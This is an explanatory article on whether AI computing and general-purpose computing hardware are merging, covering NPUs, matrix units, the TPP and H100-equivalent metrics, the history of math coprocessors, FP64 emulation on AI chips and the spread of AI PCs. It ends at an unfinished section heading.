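# Whether AI computing and general-purpose computing are merging

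## What do "AI computing" and "general-purpose computing" mean?

General-purpose computing is the work that computers have done for decades, such as running operating systems, databases, spreadsheets, and web browsers. A chip called the central processing unit (CPU) does most of it. AI computing is the work of creating and running neural networks, which are programs whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers tuned on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Specialized chips in data centers do the heaviest part of that work. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the number of such chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million. The boundary between the two kinds of computing has blurred in recent years, because phones and PCs now carry small circuits for neural networks next to the CPU, and some makers of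 server CPUs have put similar circuits into the CPU itself.

A society that wanted to slow AI down and leave the rest of computing alone would need to tell the two apart. Such a policy would be an example of differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes it as changing the relative timing of new technologies to reduce a risk, by delaying those that raise the risk and advancing those that defend against it or can substitute for the risky ones. The paper says this requires people to be able to identify a technology's effects and shift its timing relative to other technologies. If the same chip is used for AI and ordinary computing, a limit on the chip delays both.

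Hardware is an obvious place to apply a limit on AI because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case and recommends that regulators exempt small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from any such limit. This works only if regulators can tell exempt computing from the rest, and how hard that is depends on what the circuits do.

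### A matrix multiplication by hand

A neural network consists mostly of layers, and most of the arithmetic in a layer is the multiplication of one grid of numbers (a matrix) by another. Take a layer with four parameters, or weights, in a grid: 5 and 6 in the top row, 7 and 8 in the bottom row. Two words enter the layer, each in the form of two numbers, (1, 2) for the first word and (3, 4) for the second. To get the output, multiply each word's pair by each column of weights and add up:

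- First word: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = **19**, and 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = **22**
- Second word: 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = **43**, and 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = **50**

That is eight multiplications and some adding. There are no decisions to make, and none of the four sums depends on another, so four people with pencils could do them at the same time. Each number is also used twice (the weight 5 goes into the sums for both words), and this reuse grows with the size of the grids. At a realistic size, multiplying two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 69 billion multiply-and-add steps on only 34 million input numbers, with each number used in 4,096 steps.

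A CPU can do all this, but inefficiently. It normally works through each sum as a loop with a counter, as the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) explains, so it uses time and energy to run the loop as well as to do the arithmetic. Fetching the inputs for one multiply-and-add can also take 10 to 100 times as much energy as the operation itself, according to *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016). A matrix unit is a circuit that avoids most of the loop overhead and data movement by fetching a block of numbers once and using each number many times under a single instruction.

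### CPUs, GPUs and NPUs

The CPU's strength is flexibility. It copes well with programs that branch, wait for input and jump around in memory, as most ordinary software does. CPUs are also needed in AI data centers, where a single one often coordinates four or more AI chips, according to *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers who began training neural networks on GPUs. Modern GPUs also contain matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Large data-center GPUs and Google's TPU are both AI accelerators, which are separate chips that mainly do AI work.

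A neural processing unit (NPU) is a low-power block inside a phone or PC chip that runs neural networks. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) describes a common layout, found in designs from Qualcomm, Intel, AMD and Huawei: a scalar unit for control, a vector unit for general work on rows of numbers, and a matrix unit for multiplications. This design trades flexibility for lower power use. According to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025), GPU threads (separate streams of instructions) can branch and fetch data independently, whereas a single NPU thread applies the same operation to a whole block of numbers. Usage of the term varies. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) applies "NPU" to data-center chips such as the TPU, which are far more powerful than anything in a phone.

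The matrix unit is a component found in several types of chip. GPUs and NPUs have them, and so do some CPUs, such as Intel's fifth-generation Xeon server processors, which include one called Advanced Matrix Extensions. The presence of a matrix unit therefore doesn't distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones. The chips differ in how many multiplications the unit can do and how fast the rest of the chip can supply it with data.

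### Training, inference and the size of a number

Training sets a model's weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a vast amount of data. Inference is running the finished model. In the hand-worked layer, training would be the search that found the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8, and inference is the multiplication with those weights fixed. Training is the part of developing a model that takes the most computation, but once it is over, many copies of the model can run at once.

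Both jobs take fewer resources when each number uses fewer bits. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format 16. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, and that common formats for AI have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. Neural networks still work well despite this rounding.

*Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the processors in several phones and found that the rule does not always hold. On a Xiaomi 15, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubled the speed of the NPU's matrix unit, from 7.96 trillion to 16.15 trillion operations per second, but slowed the GPU from 4.23 trillion to 2.53 trillion. Rounding can also reduce quality. Storing a model's intermediate results as 16-bit integers on a fixed scale more than doubled speed and cut energy use by over half,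 but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by 4.7% to 20.7% in matched tests.

Smaller numbers also take less time to fetch, which often matters more than faster arithmetic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read essentially all the weights again. A model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each occupies 3.5 gigabytes. The Xiaomi's CPU can read 57 to 60 gigabytes a second from memory (its memory bandwidth), so it cannot produce more than about 17 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Cai and colleagues measured 13.2. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would fill 14 gigabytes, and the limit would drop to about 4 tokens a second.

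When a processor reads a prompt, all the words are available at the start, so it can fetch a weight once and apply it to every word, as the 5 was used for both words in the hand-worked layer. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. The table gives Cai and colleagues' results for the three processors of the Xiaomi 15 with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights. The CPU and GPU ran the open-source program llama.cpp, and the NPU ran Qualcomm's own software.

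| Processor | Peak measured arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Reading a prompt | Writing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | below 0.4 trillion operations/s | 57–60 GB/s | 329 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s |
| GPU | 4.23 trillion (16-bit) | 57–60 GB/s | 681 tokens/s | 49 tokens/s |
| NPU | 7.96 trillion (16-bit), 16.15 trillion (8-bit) | 39.7 GB/s | 1,219 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s |

The NPU was by far the fastest processor at reading text and the slowest at writing it. Its matrix unit could do about 400 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit weight from main memory, but writing a token takes only two operations per weight. The NPU matched the CPU at writing when the model had 7 billion weights and used the more aggressive rounding. Still, a phone's general-purpose processor is often better at writing, which is the part of AI that users watch on the screen.

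### TOPS, TPP and the H100-equivalent

Chip makers advertise AI speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. By convention, one multiply-and-add counts as two operations. An imaginary NPU with 10,000 circuits, each completing 2 billion multiply-and-adds a second, would perform 10,000 × 2 billion × 2 = 40 trillion operations per second, or 40 TOPS. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* gives 40 TOPS as the minimum for a Copilot+ PC, the company's label for Windows machines with a fast NPU. For arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and very large values, the corresponding unit is TFLOP/s.

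Comparing two chips by TOPS is misleading if one figure refers to 8-bit numbers and the other to 16-bit numbers. US export controls avoid this problem by using total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, defines TPP in its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as twice the number of multiply-and-adds per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. Since datasheets already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, TPP is TOPS times bit length. A chip with 600 TOPS at 8 bits and a chip with 300 TOPS at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800.

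Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU released in 2022, has become the standard yardstick. A draft treaty against building superintelligent AI, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes its speed as 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits:

- H100: 990 × 16 = a TPP of **15,840**, which defines one H100-equivalent
- NPU of 40 TOPS, at 8 bits: 40 × 8 = a TPP of **320**, or about 0.02 H100-equivalents

So an NPU that just meets the Copilot+ minimum has about one fiftieth of an H100's capacity on paper. The 320 covers the NPU alone, while the official measure adds up every processing unit on the chip. At the Xiaomi 15's measured speeds, for instance, the NPU's matrix unit would contribute about 129 and the GPU another 68. The official measure also excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

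All of these numbers are theoretical peaks. According to CSET, a CPU reaches its maximum only with good cooling, all data already inside the processor, no waiting for memory, and no operation that depends on another. Real programs rarely come close to that maximum. Neither TOPS nor TPP includes memory bandwidth or the speed of links between chips, so fifty laptops with a combined rating of one H100-equivalent could not do an H100's work on a large model. The rating is a reasonable measure of the most a chip could contribute to AI, and a regulator can calculate it from a datasheet.

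### Merging in hardware, in use and in demand

The claim that AI computing and general-purpose computing are merging can mean at least three things, and each has different consequences for anyone who wants to restrict one without restricting the other.

The two merge in hardware when the same chips contain both kinds of circuit, even if no software comes to depend on the AI circuits. Cai and colleagues inspected the code that llama.cpp runs on phone NPUs and found that it used only the vector unit, not the matrix unit, which made large multiplications roughly 30 times slower. If an AI program can run without the matrix unit, so can a calendar or a web browser. A rule that counted every chip with a matrix unit as an AI chip would cover the phone's chip, but the manufacturer could in principle disable the unit without affecting ordinary software. Intel set a partial precedent with its 2021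 Alder Lake CPUs. According to CSET, the company disabled a set of vector instructions, first through the chip's internal code and later by physically fusing it off.

Merging in use means that ordinary software relies on AI functions, whether or not the user's own machine has AI circuits. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers often deploy a trained model as one component of another product or service. The model can run in a distant data center, so an old laptop with a plain CPU could depend on AI every time its owner searched a mailbox. A limit on data-center AI chips could then break the mail program, even if the limit correctly exempted every ordinary processor.

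When the two merge in demand, AI buyers determine which general-purpose chips companies make and on what terms everyone else can buy them. A mild version has already occurred. The companies that make memory for AI chips also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips drove up prices across all of these industries in 2025. Memory can cost more even for a car that has no AI hardware or software. In a stronger version, CPU makers would design their main products around AI customers, and a limit on AI would then also reduce funding for new ordinary processors. For memory, a limit on AI would probably help other buyers at first, since factories that lost AI orders would have more to sell to the makers of phones and consoles.

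## Does computing hardware tend to merge or to specialise?

Neural accelerators, like some earlier specialised circuits, have ended up beside the CPU, and the history of computing suggests two patterns they might follow. In one, the CPU absorbs a specialised chip and the separate product disappears. In the other, some kind of work becomes valuable enough to justify the cost of its own chips, and its users move it off the CPU. Absorption would make it hard to restrict AI hardware without restricting every computer, while specialisation would keep AI hardware separate from general-purpose computers.

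### How the CPU absorbed other chips

The processors in early PCs could do arithmetic only on whole numbers. A program that needed fractions or very large values had to build each operation out of many whole-number steps, which was slow. In 1980 Intel introduced the 8087, a separate chip that did floating-point arithmetic in hardware and had more transistors than the 8086 CPU it worked with. IBM's first PC had an empty socket for the 8087, and engineers, scientists and heavy spreadsheet users paid extra for the chip. Intel followed with the 80287 and 80387 for its next two generations of CPU, and companies such as Weitek and Cyrix sold competing chips.

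In 1989 Intel built the floating-point unit into its 486 processor, which it later sold as the 486DX. This removed the delay of passing instructions and numbers between two chips. It was also practical by then, because the 486 had 1.2 million transistors, compared with 29,000 in the 8086. Once many customers wanted both functions, one chip in one socket also cost less than two. Intel still sold a cheaper version from 1991, the 486SX, with the floating-point unit disabled. The "coprocessor" it offered as an upgrade was a complete 486DX that took over from the original chip. From the Pentium of 1993 onward the unit was standard, and the market for separate PC math coprocessors disappeared.

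Vector instructions, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers, merged further into the general-purpose processor. Intel added them to its PC processors in 1997 and extended them in 1999. AMD's 64-bit version of the PC instruction set, introduced in 2003, made a set called SSE2 standard on every processor. Compilers began to use SSE2 for everyday floating-point arithmetic, so within a few years the merging in hardware had led to merging in use. Intel could sell a working 486 with its floating-point unit switched off, but a current PC processor with its SSE2 circuits switched off could not run ordinary 64-bit software. The vector instructions that Intel disabled in Alder Lake were a newer, optional set.

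Graphics merged with the CPU only in part. Intel put basic graphics into the CPU's companion chips in 1999, into the same package as the CPU in 2010, and onto the same piece of silicon in 2011. Most office PCs no longer needed a graphics card. But gamers, designers and scientists kept buying separate, more expensive GPUs, which became a larger business and developed into today's AI accelerators.

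### Myer and Sutherland's wheel

Engineers noticed long before the 8087 that functions can leave the processor and come back. In *On the Design of Display Processors* (1968), T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described trying to design a processor to drive a computer screen. They began with a simple scheme and kept adding commands that seemed useful, until the display processor had become a full computer with some graphics features. They then felt they needed to give this computer a simple helper to handle the screen, and the helper began to grow in the same way. Each repetition of this cycle left them with the original design plus one more general-purpose computer. They called the cycle the "wheel of reincarnation".

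People disagree about whether the wheel still turns. In TUHS's *Origins of the frame buffer device* (2023), a mailing-list discussion among Unix historians and veterans, the programmer Rob Pike said it seemed to have rusted solid about a decade earlier. Another participant replied that the history of GPUs since 1970 showed it turning decade after decade. Graphics hardware partly supports both views, since basic graphics did return to the CPU while more powerful graphics hardware has stayed separate. Myer and Sutherland's account comes from a single design project and explains why engineers add features, but it explains little about which designs find enough buyers to survive.

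### When a specialised chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that CPUs benefited for decades from a cycle in which sales paid for better chips, which then attracted more buyers. A specialised chip could beat a CPU on work with many calculations that can run at once, follow a predictable pattern, seldom need distant data and tolerate low precision. But CPUs soon caught up because they were improving by almost half every year.

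The obstacle for the specialised chip is the fixed cost of developing it. Thompson and Spanuth put this at about $80 million for the newest manufacturing technology in 2018 and $30 million for an older one. A CPU maker can spread such a sum over many millions of buyers, but the maker of a chip for one application cannot. Their model therefore asks how many chips an application must need before a custom design pays. It assumes that either kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture, that a CPU carries another $50 of fixed costs, and that users replace a CPU every four years. Take a custom design that costs $30 million and sells 81,000 units:

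- Each unit carries $30 million ÷ 81,000, or about $370, of development cost, so it costs **$420** in total.
- The same money buys 4.2 CPUs at $100 each, which last 4.2 × 4, or about **17 years**.
- If CPUs improve by 8% a year, a buyer who keeps upgrading enjoys an average speed over those years of about twice that of the first CPU. The custom chip breaks even if it is **2 times** as fast.
- If CPUs improve by 48% a year, the average is about 110 times the speed of the first CPU, so the custom chip must be **110 times** as fast.

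In general, the break-even speed-up is (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT), where T is the number of years and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement. Both rates in the example are historical. Thompson and Spanuth take them from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose figures show CPU performance per dollar improving by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. The slowdown cut the number of chips an application needs by a factor of 5 to 12:

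| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The smallest numbers in the table are somewhat doubtful. At 15,000 units, a custom chip costs as much as 20 CPUs, so the model compares them over about 80 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. The direction of the result is still sound, because a custom chip keeps its lead longer when CPUs improve slowly.

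In this account, most ordinary software stays on the CPU. Rewriting a program for a different kind of chip also costs money, and Thompson and Spanuth estimate the cost at $11 per line of code. At that rate, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million, if it were technically possible at all.

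The argument's last step is that specialisation reinforces itself. Each group of users that leaves the CPU takes away revenue that would have funded better CPUs, so CPUs improve more slowly and the next group has more reason to leave. Chipmaking was already hard to finance. A leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion, and the number of companies running one had fallen from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 by 2014–2016. In the 2021 journal version, Thompson and Spanuth warn of a split between "fast lane" applications with powerful specialised chips and "slow lane" ones stuck on general-purpose chips whose progress fades.

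Events since then support the first half of this argument better than the second. AI has moved to its own chips on an enormous scale. But many of the experts Thompson and Spanuth interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be profitable, and manufacturers have since gone well beyond it, with 5-nanometre phone chips in 2020 and 3-nanometre ones in 2023. CPU makers use the same factories, so money from phone and AI chips still helps pay for the manufacturing technology behind ordinary processors, even when users have moved from CPUs to those chips. Processors in the slow lane are therefore less isolated than the model implies.

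### The falling share of general-purpose devices

A much-cited estimate seems to show that computing hardware specialised long ago. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, found that general-purpose devices supplied 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 (some summaries say 40%) and only 3% in 2007. They multiplied the number of devices of each type by that type's speed in millions of instructions per second. The general-purpose group consisted of PCs, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. According to research notes by Vipul Naik, PCs made up 66% of this group's capacity in 2007, consoles 25%, phones and organisers 6%, and servers and mainframes 3%.

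The application-specific group consisted of GPUs, microcontrollers in cars and appliances, and signal processors in devices such as modems and CD players. This list was incomplete, as Hilbert and López knew, so a full count would make the general-purpose share even smaller.

The 3% is less striking than it sounds because Hilbert and López classed GPUs as application-specific, even when they were integrated graphics in an ordinary PC. GPUs supplied most of the world's capacity from the mid-1990s on. One office computer therefore added to both groups, and faster graphics reduced its "general-purpose" share. The estimate also measures what the hardware could do if it ran all the time, which a graphics chip in an office rarely does. General-purpose capacity still grew by 61% a year, or roughly 20,000-fold over the whole period, and lost share only because application-specific capacity grew by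 86% a year.

Hilbert and López's totals may also be too high. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which its publisher now marks as out of date, estimated the world's capacity in 2015 from spending on hardware. If Hilbert and López's 2007 figure and this estimate were both right, capacity would have grown by only 0% to 25% a year from 2007 to 2015, a sudden and unexplained slowdown. Hilbert and López's data do show specialised circuits spreading quickly, but many of those circuits were inside general-purpose computers.

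### Scientific computing on AI chips

Scientific computing is a good present-day test because it shares hardware with AI. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors. Thompson and Spanuth report that 2018 was the first year in which such processors added more performance to the list than CPUs did. Most were GPUs, which suited both scientists and AI developers.

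The two groups want different arithmetic, however. Simulations of weather, molecules and fluids mostly use 64-bit floating-point numbers (FP64, or double precision), which hold about 16 decimal digits, while neural networks work with far less precision. If AI and other computing were merging, new accelerators would keep fast circuits for both kinds of arithmetic. For *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) collected manufacturers' specifications for recent chips and tested three of them. The figures below are in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. The last column is for matrix multiplication that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with 8-bit circuits, at the more accurate of the settings they tried.

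| GPU | 64-bit circuits, specification | 64-bit circuits, best measured | Emulated, best measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 36 | 131 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 74 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | not tested | up to 200, by Nvidia's specification |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 69 | 136 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | not tested | not tested |

Nvidia cut the 64-bit arithmetic rate by about 97% between the B200 and the B300. As language models spread, GPU makers used their limited silicon for low-precision matrix units, according to *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) likewise predicts that 64-bit progress will slow because Nvidia is using those transistors for other formats. The later Rubin GPU regains most of what the B300 lost, but its 64-bit rate is still below the B200's, while its 8-bit rate is almost four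 times the B200's.

Emulation lets scientists use the AI circuits instead. It works like long multiplication. A machine that can handle only two-digit numbers can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if it splits them into 12 and 34 and into 56 and 78, multiplies each part of the first number by each part of the second, and adds the four results with the right number of zeros. The original Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this with whole matrices. It needs seven or eight slices per matrix for full accuracy, so it takes up to 64 low-precision matrix multiplications.

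A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders and needs fewer multiplications. To calculate 6 × 8, it could divide both numbers by 7 and multiply the remainders, 6 and 1, to get 6. Dividing by 9 instead gives remainders of 6 and 8, and their product, 48, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 9. The only number below 63 that leaves 6 when divided by 7 and 3 when divided by 9 is 48, which is the answer. The method needs one multiplication per divisor, and with 8-bit integers, 15 or 16 divisors preserve 64-bit accuracy.

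On the B300, emulation ran up to 67 times as fast as the chip's native 64-bit circuits at the setting in the table, and *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports speedups of up to 83 times. These ratios are large mainly because the native circuits are slow. On AMD's MI355X, which has fast 64-bit circuits, emulation was about twice as fast.

Scientists who rely on emulation also have to follow the number formats AI developers prefer. Early implementations of Ozaki II used 8-bit integers, but Nvidia then cut integer performance as well, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 330 trillion on the B300. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) presents a new technique that was needed to make the scheme work with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

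Researchers disagree about how far this can go. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), Matsuoka argues that emulation can replace 64-bit hardware. He notes that Nvidia has committed to emulation as the official route to 64-bit matrix performance on Rubin, and that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has named it as a fallback. But Nvidia's figure of 200 trillion is preliminary, and *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) points out that the company has not published the algorithm or matrix sizes behind it.

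Świrydowicz and colleagues think emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks they examined did not spend most of their effort on large matrix multiplications, which are what the Ozaki schemes speed up. Even where the method applied, it had costs:

- With 16 divisors, it was clearly faster than the 64-bit circuits of the B200 only for matrices of about 4,096 by 4,096 or more, and the MI355X needed larger ones still.
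- For the largest matrices, total memory use rose from 37.5 gigabytes to about 120.
- Accuracy broke down when the numbers within a matrix differed too widely in size.

In their tests, emulation also gave identical answers on all three GPUs, which the native 64-bit circuits did not. All the authors work for AMD, which plans to sell a GPU with strong 64-bit circuits, the MI430X, so their conclusion suits their employer. Eleven programs are also a small sample. The answer depends on how much scientific work programmers can rewrite as large matrix multiplications, which nobody has yet shown across a broad set of real applications.

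*A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration of Ab Initio Electronic Structure Calculations* (2026) describes emulation as a way to promote the convergence of scientific and AI hardware. This convergence is one-sided, because the circuits have become more specialised for AI and scientists are adapting their software to chips designed for AI buyers. Demand is merging in the sense that both groups now rely on the same chips, so a limit on AI accelerators would also affect laboratories that train no neural networks, unless they can buy a chip like the MI430X.

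### Small accelerators and large ones

The accelerators in phones and PCs fit the pattern of absorption. An NPU is part of a chip that the customer is buying anyway, and it shares the chip's memory and manufacturing. This mostly removes Thompson and Spanuth's break-even problem, because every phone buyer helps pay for the NPU's design, whether or not they use it. In their own data, the CPU occupied less than 20% of an iPhone's main chip by 2018, and specialised circuits, including a neural engine, filled much of the rest. They counted this as specialisation. The circuits were specialised, but customers still bought one general-purpose device with one main chip.

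The math coprocessor is a discouraging precedent for efforts to restrict AI hardware. A 1985 law restricting chips with floating-point hardware would have affected only a small group of specialists at first, but by the mid-1990s it would have covered nearly every new PC.

Large data-center accelerators fit the pattern of specialisation. Their matrix units fill entire chips, and they need memory that would be far too expensive for an ordinary computer. Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, more than 350 times as much as the Xiaomi phone in the earlier comparison. Demand is also large enough to justify developing them. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, the number of chips needed to recover the development cost rises in proportion to that cost. Even if a modern AI chip cost 100 times as much to develop as their $30 million example, a tenfold speed-up would pay off at about 2.7 million chips, and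 companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of all designs by late 2025. CPUs could take over some of the lighter work, and some server CPUs now have matrix units to do so, but adding a whole data-center GPU would make a CPU too expensive for everything else.

Graphics is the closest precedent for AI hardware as a whole, because it has both merged and specialised. Powerful GPUs remain a separate product, so a regulator can still count them. But they are no longer used only for graphics, which shows that a chip can remain easy to identify while its uses change.

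## How many phones and PCs have neural accelerators?

Neural accelerators (NPUs) are most common in phones, where only the cheaper models still lack one. They used to be rare in PCs, but about half of new PCs in the United States now have one. The share among all PCs in use is much lower, perhaps one in five at the end of 2026, because people keep a PC for years.

Research firms mostly publish shipment figures, and The Next Web's *The average American PC now costs more than $1,000* points out that these count units sent to shops and distributors, not machines people have bought. In early 2026, for example, shops and distributors stocked up before price rises, so shipments exceeded purchases.

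### Phone and PC chips since 2017

The first phones with NPUs went on sale in late 2017, using Huawei's Kirin 970 chip and Apple's A11, which was in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X. Apple has put an NPU in every new iPhone chip since, so almost every iPhone still in regular use has one. Google followed in 2021 with the Tensor chip in its Pixel phones. Qualcomm and MediaTek, which supply most Android manufacturers, added NPUs more gradually. Qualcomm's phone chips already had a signal processor for sound and images, and the company added a matrix unit to it in phones sold from 2019, so the date of its first NPU depends on how NPU is defined.

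PCs got NPUs later than phones did. Apple's M1 brought the NPU to Macs in 2020, and AMD and Intel first put NPUs in laptop processors in 2023. The table gives the speeds that manufacturers advertise for the NPU alone.

| Year | Chip | Used in | NPU speed (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Apple A11 | iPhone 8, iPhone X | 0.6 |
| 2018 | Apple A12 | iPhone XS | 5 |
| 2020 | Apple A14 and M1 | iPhone 12, Macs | 11 |
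| 2022 | Apple A16 | iPhone 14 Pro | 17 |
| 2023 | Apple A17 Pro | iPhone 15 Pro | 35 |
| 2023 | Intel Meteor Lake | Windows laptops | about 11 |
| 2024 | Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite | Windows laptops | 45 |
| 2024 | Intel Lunar Lake | Windows laptops | up to 48 |
| 2024 | AMD Strix Point | Windows laptops | 50 |
| 2026 | Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | Windows laptops | 80 |

Apple's figure rose almost 60-fold in six years, but the jump from 17 to 35 TOPS is probably due largely to a switch from quoting 16-bit operations to 8-bit ones. Google doesn't publish a TOPS figure for its Tensor chips, and Qualcomm and MediaTek usually say only how much faster the NPU in their recent phone chips is than the previous year's. Measurements are therefore more useful than advertising for comparing Android phones. Cai and colleagues, for example, recorded 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a Xiaomi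 15.

A phone needs more than an NPU to run a generative model. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative features, works on a 2020 Mac with an 11-TOPS NPU but not on the standard iPhone 15, whose NPU is rated at 17 TOPS. The most likely reason is memory, since the Mac has at least 8 gigabytes and the iPhone 15 has 6. A model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each would take up more than half of the iPhone's memory, which the operating system and other apps also need.

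Estimates of the share of phones that can run a small language model are rough. IDC, a market research firm, forecast in 2024 that phones with an NPU of at least 30 TOPS would make up 19% of that year's shipments. Since September 2025, every iPhone model that Apple itself sells has supported Apple Intelligence. 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports IDC forecasts from December 2026 that imply about 254 million iPhones among the 1.09 billion phones shipped in 2026, or about 23%. More expensive Android phones add to that share, but phones under $200, which made up 42% of shipments in 2025, add very little. The share of new phones that can run such a model is therefore probably between a quarter and 60%.

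### What counts as an AI PC

The most detailed public forecast for PCs comes from the research firm Gartner (2025), which published these figures in August 2025. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are forecasts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI PCs, share of all PCs shipped | 15.6% | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| AI laptops, share of laptops | 19.4% | 35.7% | 58.7% |
| AI desktops, share of desktops | 3.8% | 16.4% | 42.1% |
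| AI PCs shipped | 38.1 million | 77.8 million | 143.1 million |

Counterpoint Research, another research firm, gives about 39% for 2025 and forecasts about 59% for 2026, but for what it calls "AI-advanced" PCs. It sorts AI laptops into three classes. "AI basic" laptops have an NPU for entry-level tasks, "AI-advanced" ones are fast enough for more demanding generative AI, and "AI-capable" ones rely on a powerful GPU. Gartner counts any PC with an NPU. Three machines show how much the definition matters:

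- A laptop with Intel's Meteor Lake has an NPU of about 11 TOPS. Gartner would count it as an AI PC, but it falls far short of the 40 TOPS that Microsoft requires for a Copilot+ PC.
- A laptop with Lunar Lake qualifies under both definitions.
- A gaming desktop with an older CPU and a large Nvidia graphics card has no NPU, so it is not an AI PC in Gartner's sense. Its GPU can nevertheless do far more AI work than the NPU of either laptop.

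Counterpoint's figures for "AI-advanced" PCs are higher than Gartner's for all AI PCs, even though a class with stricter requirements should have a smaller share of the market. The two firms must therefore differ in their forecasts or counting methods, as well as in their definitions. Estimates of total shipments also differ between firms. Gartner's table implies that manufacturers would ship about 251 million PCs in 2025, while IDC's later figures imply about 296 million. Multiplying one firm's share by another firm's total would therefore give a meaningless number.

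Figures for actual shipments are scarcer than forecasts. Manufacturers shipped 18.8 million PCs in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia's *US PC Shipments Grew 1.0% in 2Q26* (2026), and 48.3% of them were AI PCs, according to an Omdia figure cited by MacTech (2026). HP, the second-largest PC maker, said AI PCs made up nearly 60% of its shipments in the quarter to 31 October 2026, as Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) reports. Counterpoint puts AI PCs at just over 25% of HP's shipments in the quarter to July 2025, so their share more than doubled in 15 months.

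These figures are closer to Gartner's original forecast than to its February 2026 revision, which predicted that rising prices would keep AI PCs from reaching 50% of the market until 2028 (Gartner, 2026). The worldwide share is probably lower than either figure, because the United States is a rich market and HP sells heavily to businesses, but it would have to be much lower for the 2028 date to be right.

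### Matrix units outside the NPU

Counting NPUs understates how far AI circuits have spread, because manufacturers also put matrix units into the other processors on the same chip. Intel advertises 48 TOPS from Lunar Lake's NPU, 67 from its built-in GPU and 5 from its CPU, so the NPU provides 40% of the chip's advertised AI speed.

Apple added matrix circuits to the CPU of its phone chips in 2019 and to each GPU core in 2025, with the A19 in phones and the M5 in Macs. The CPU, GPU and neural accelerator in a recent iPhone therefore all have matrix units. MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, also from 2025, uses CPU cores from the chip designer Arm that have matrix instructions.

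Manufacturers have practical reasons to put matrix units in GPUs and CPUs. A GPU with matrix units can sharpen the image in a game without sending each frame to another part of the chip, and GPUs and CPUs are easier to program than NPUs. A ban on NPUs in consumer devices would therefore achieve little unless it covered matrix units anywhere on the chip. Even then, programs could still run small models on the ordinary vector circuits, though more slowly.

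### Why buyers get an NPU

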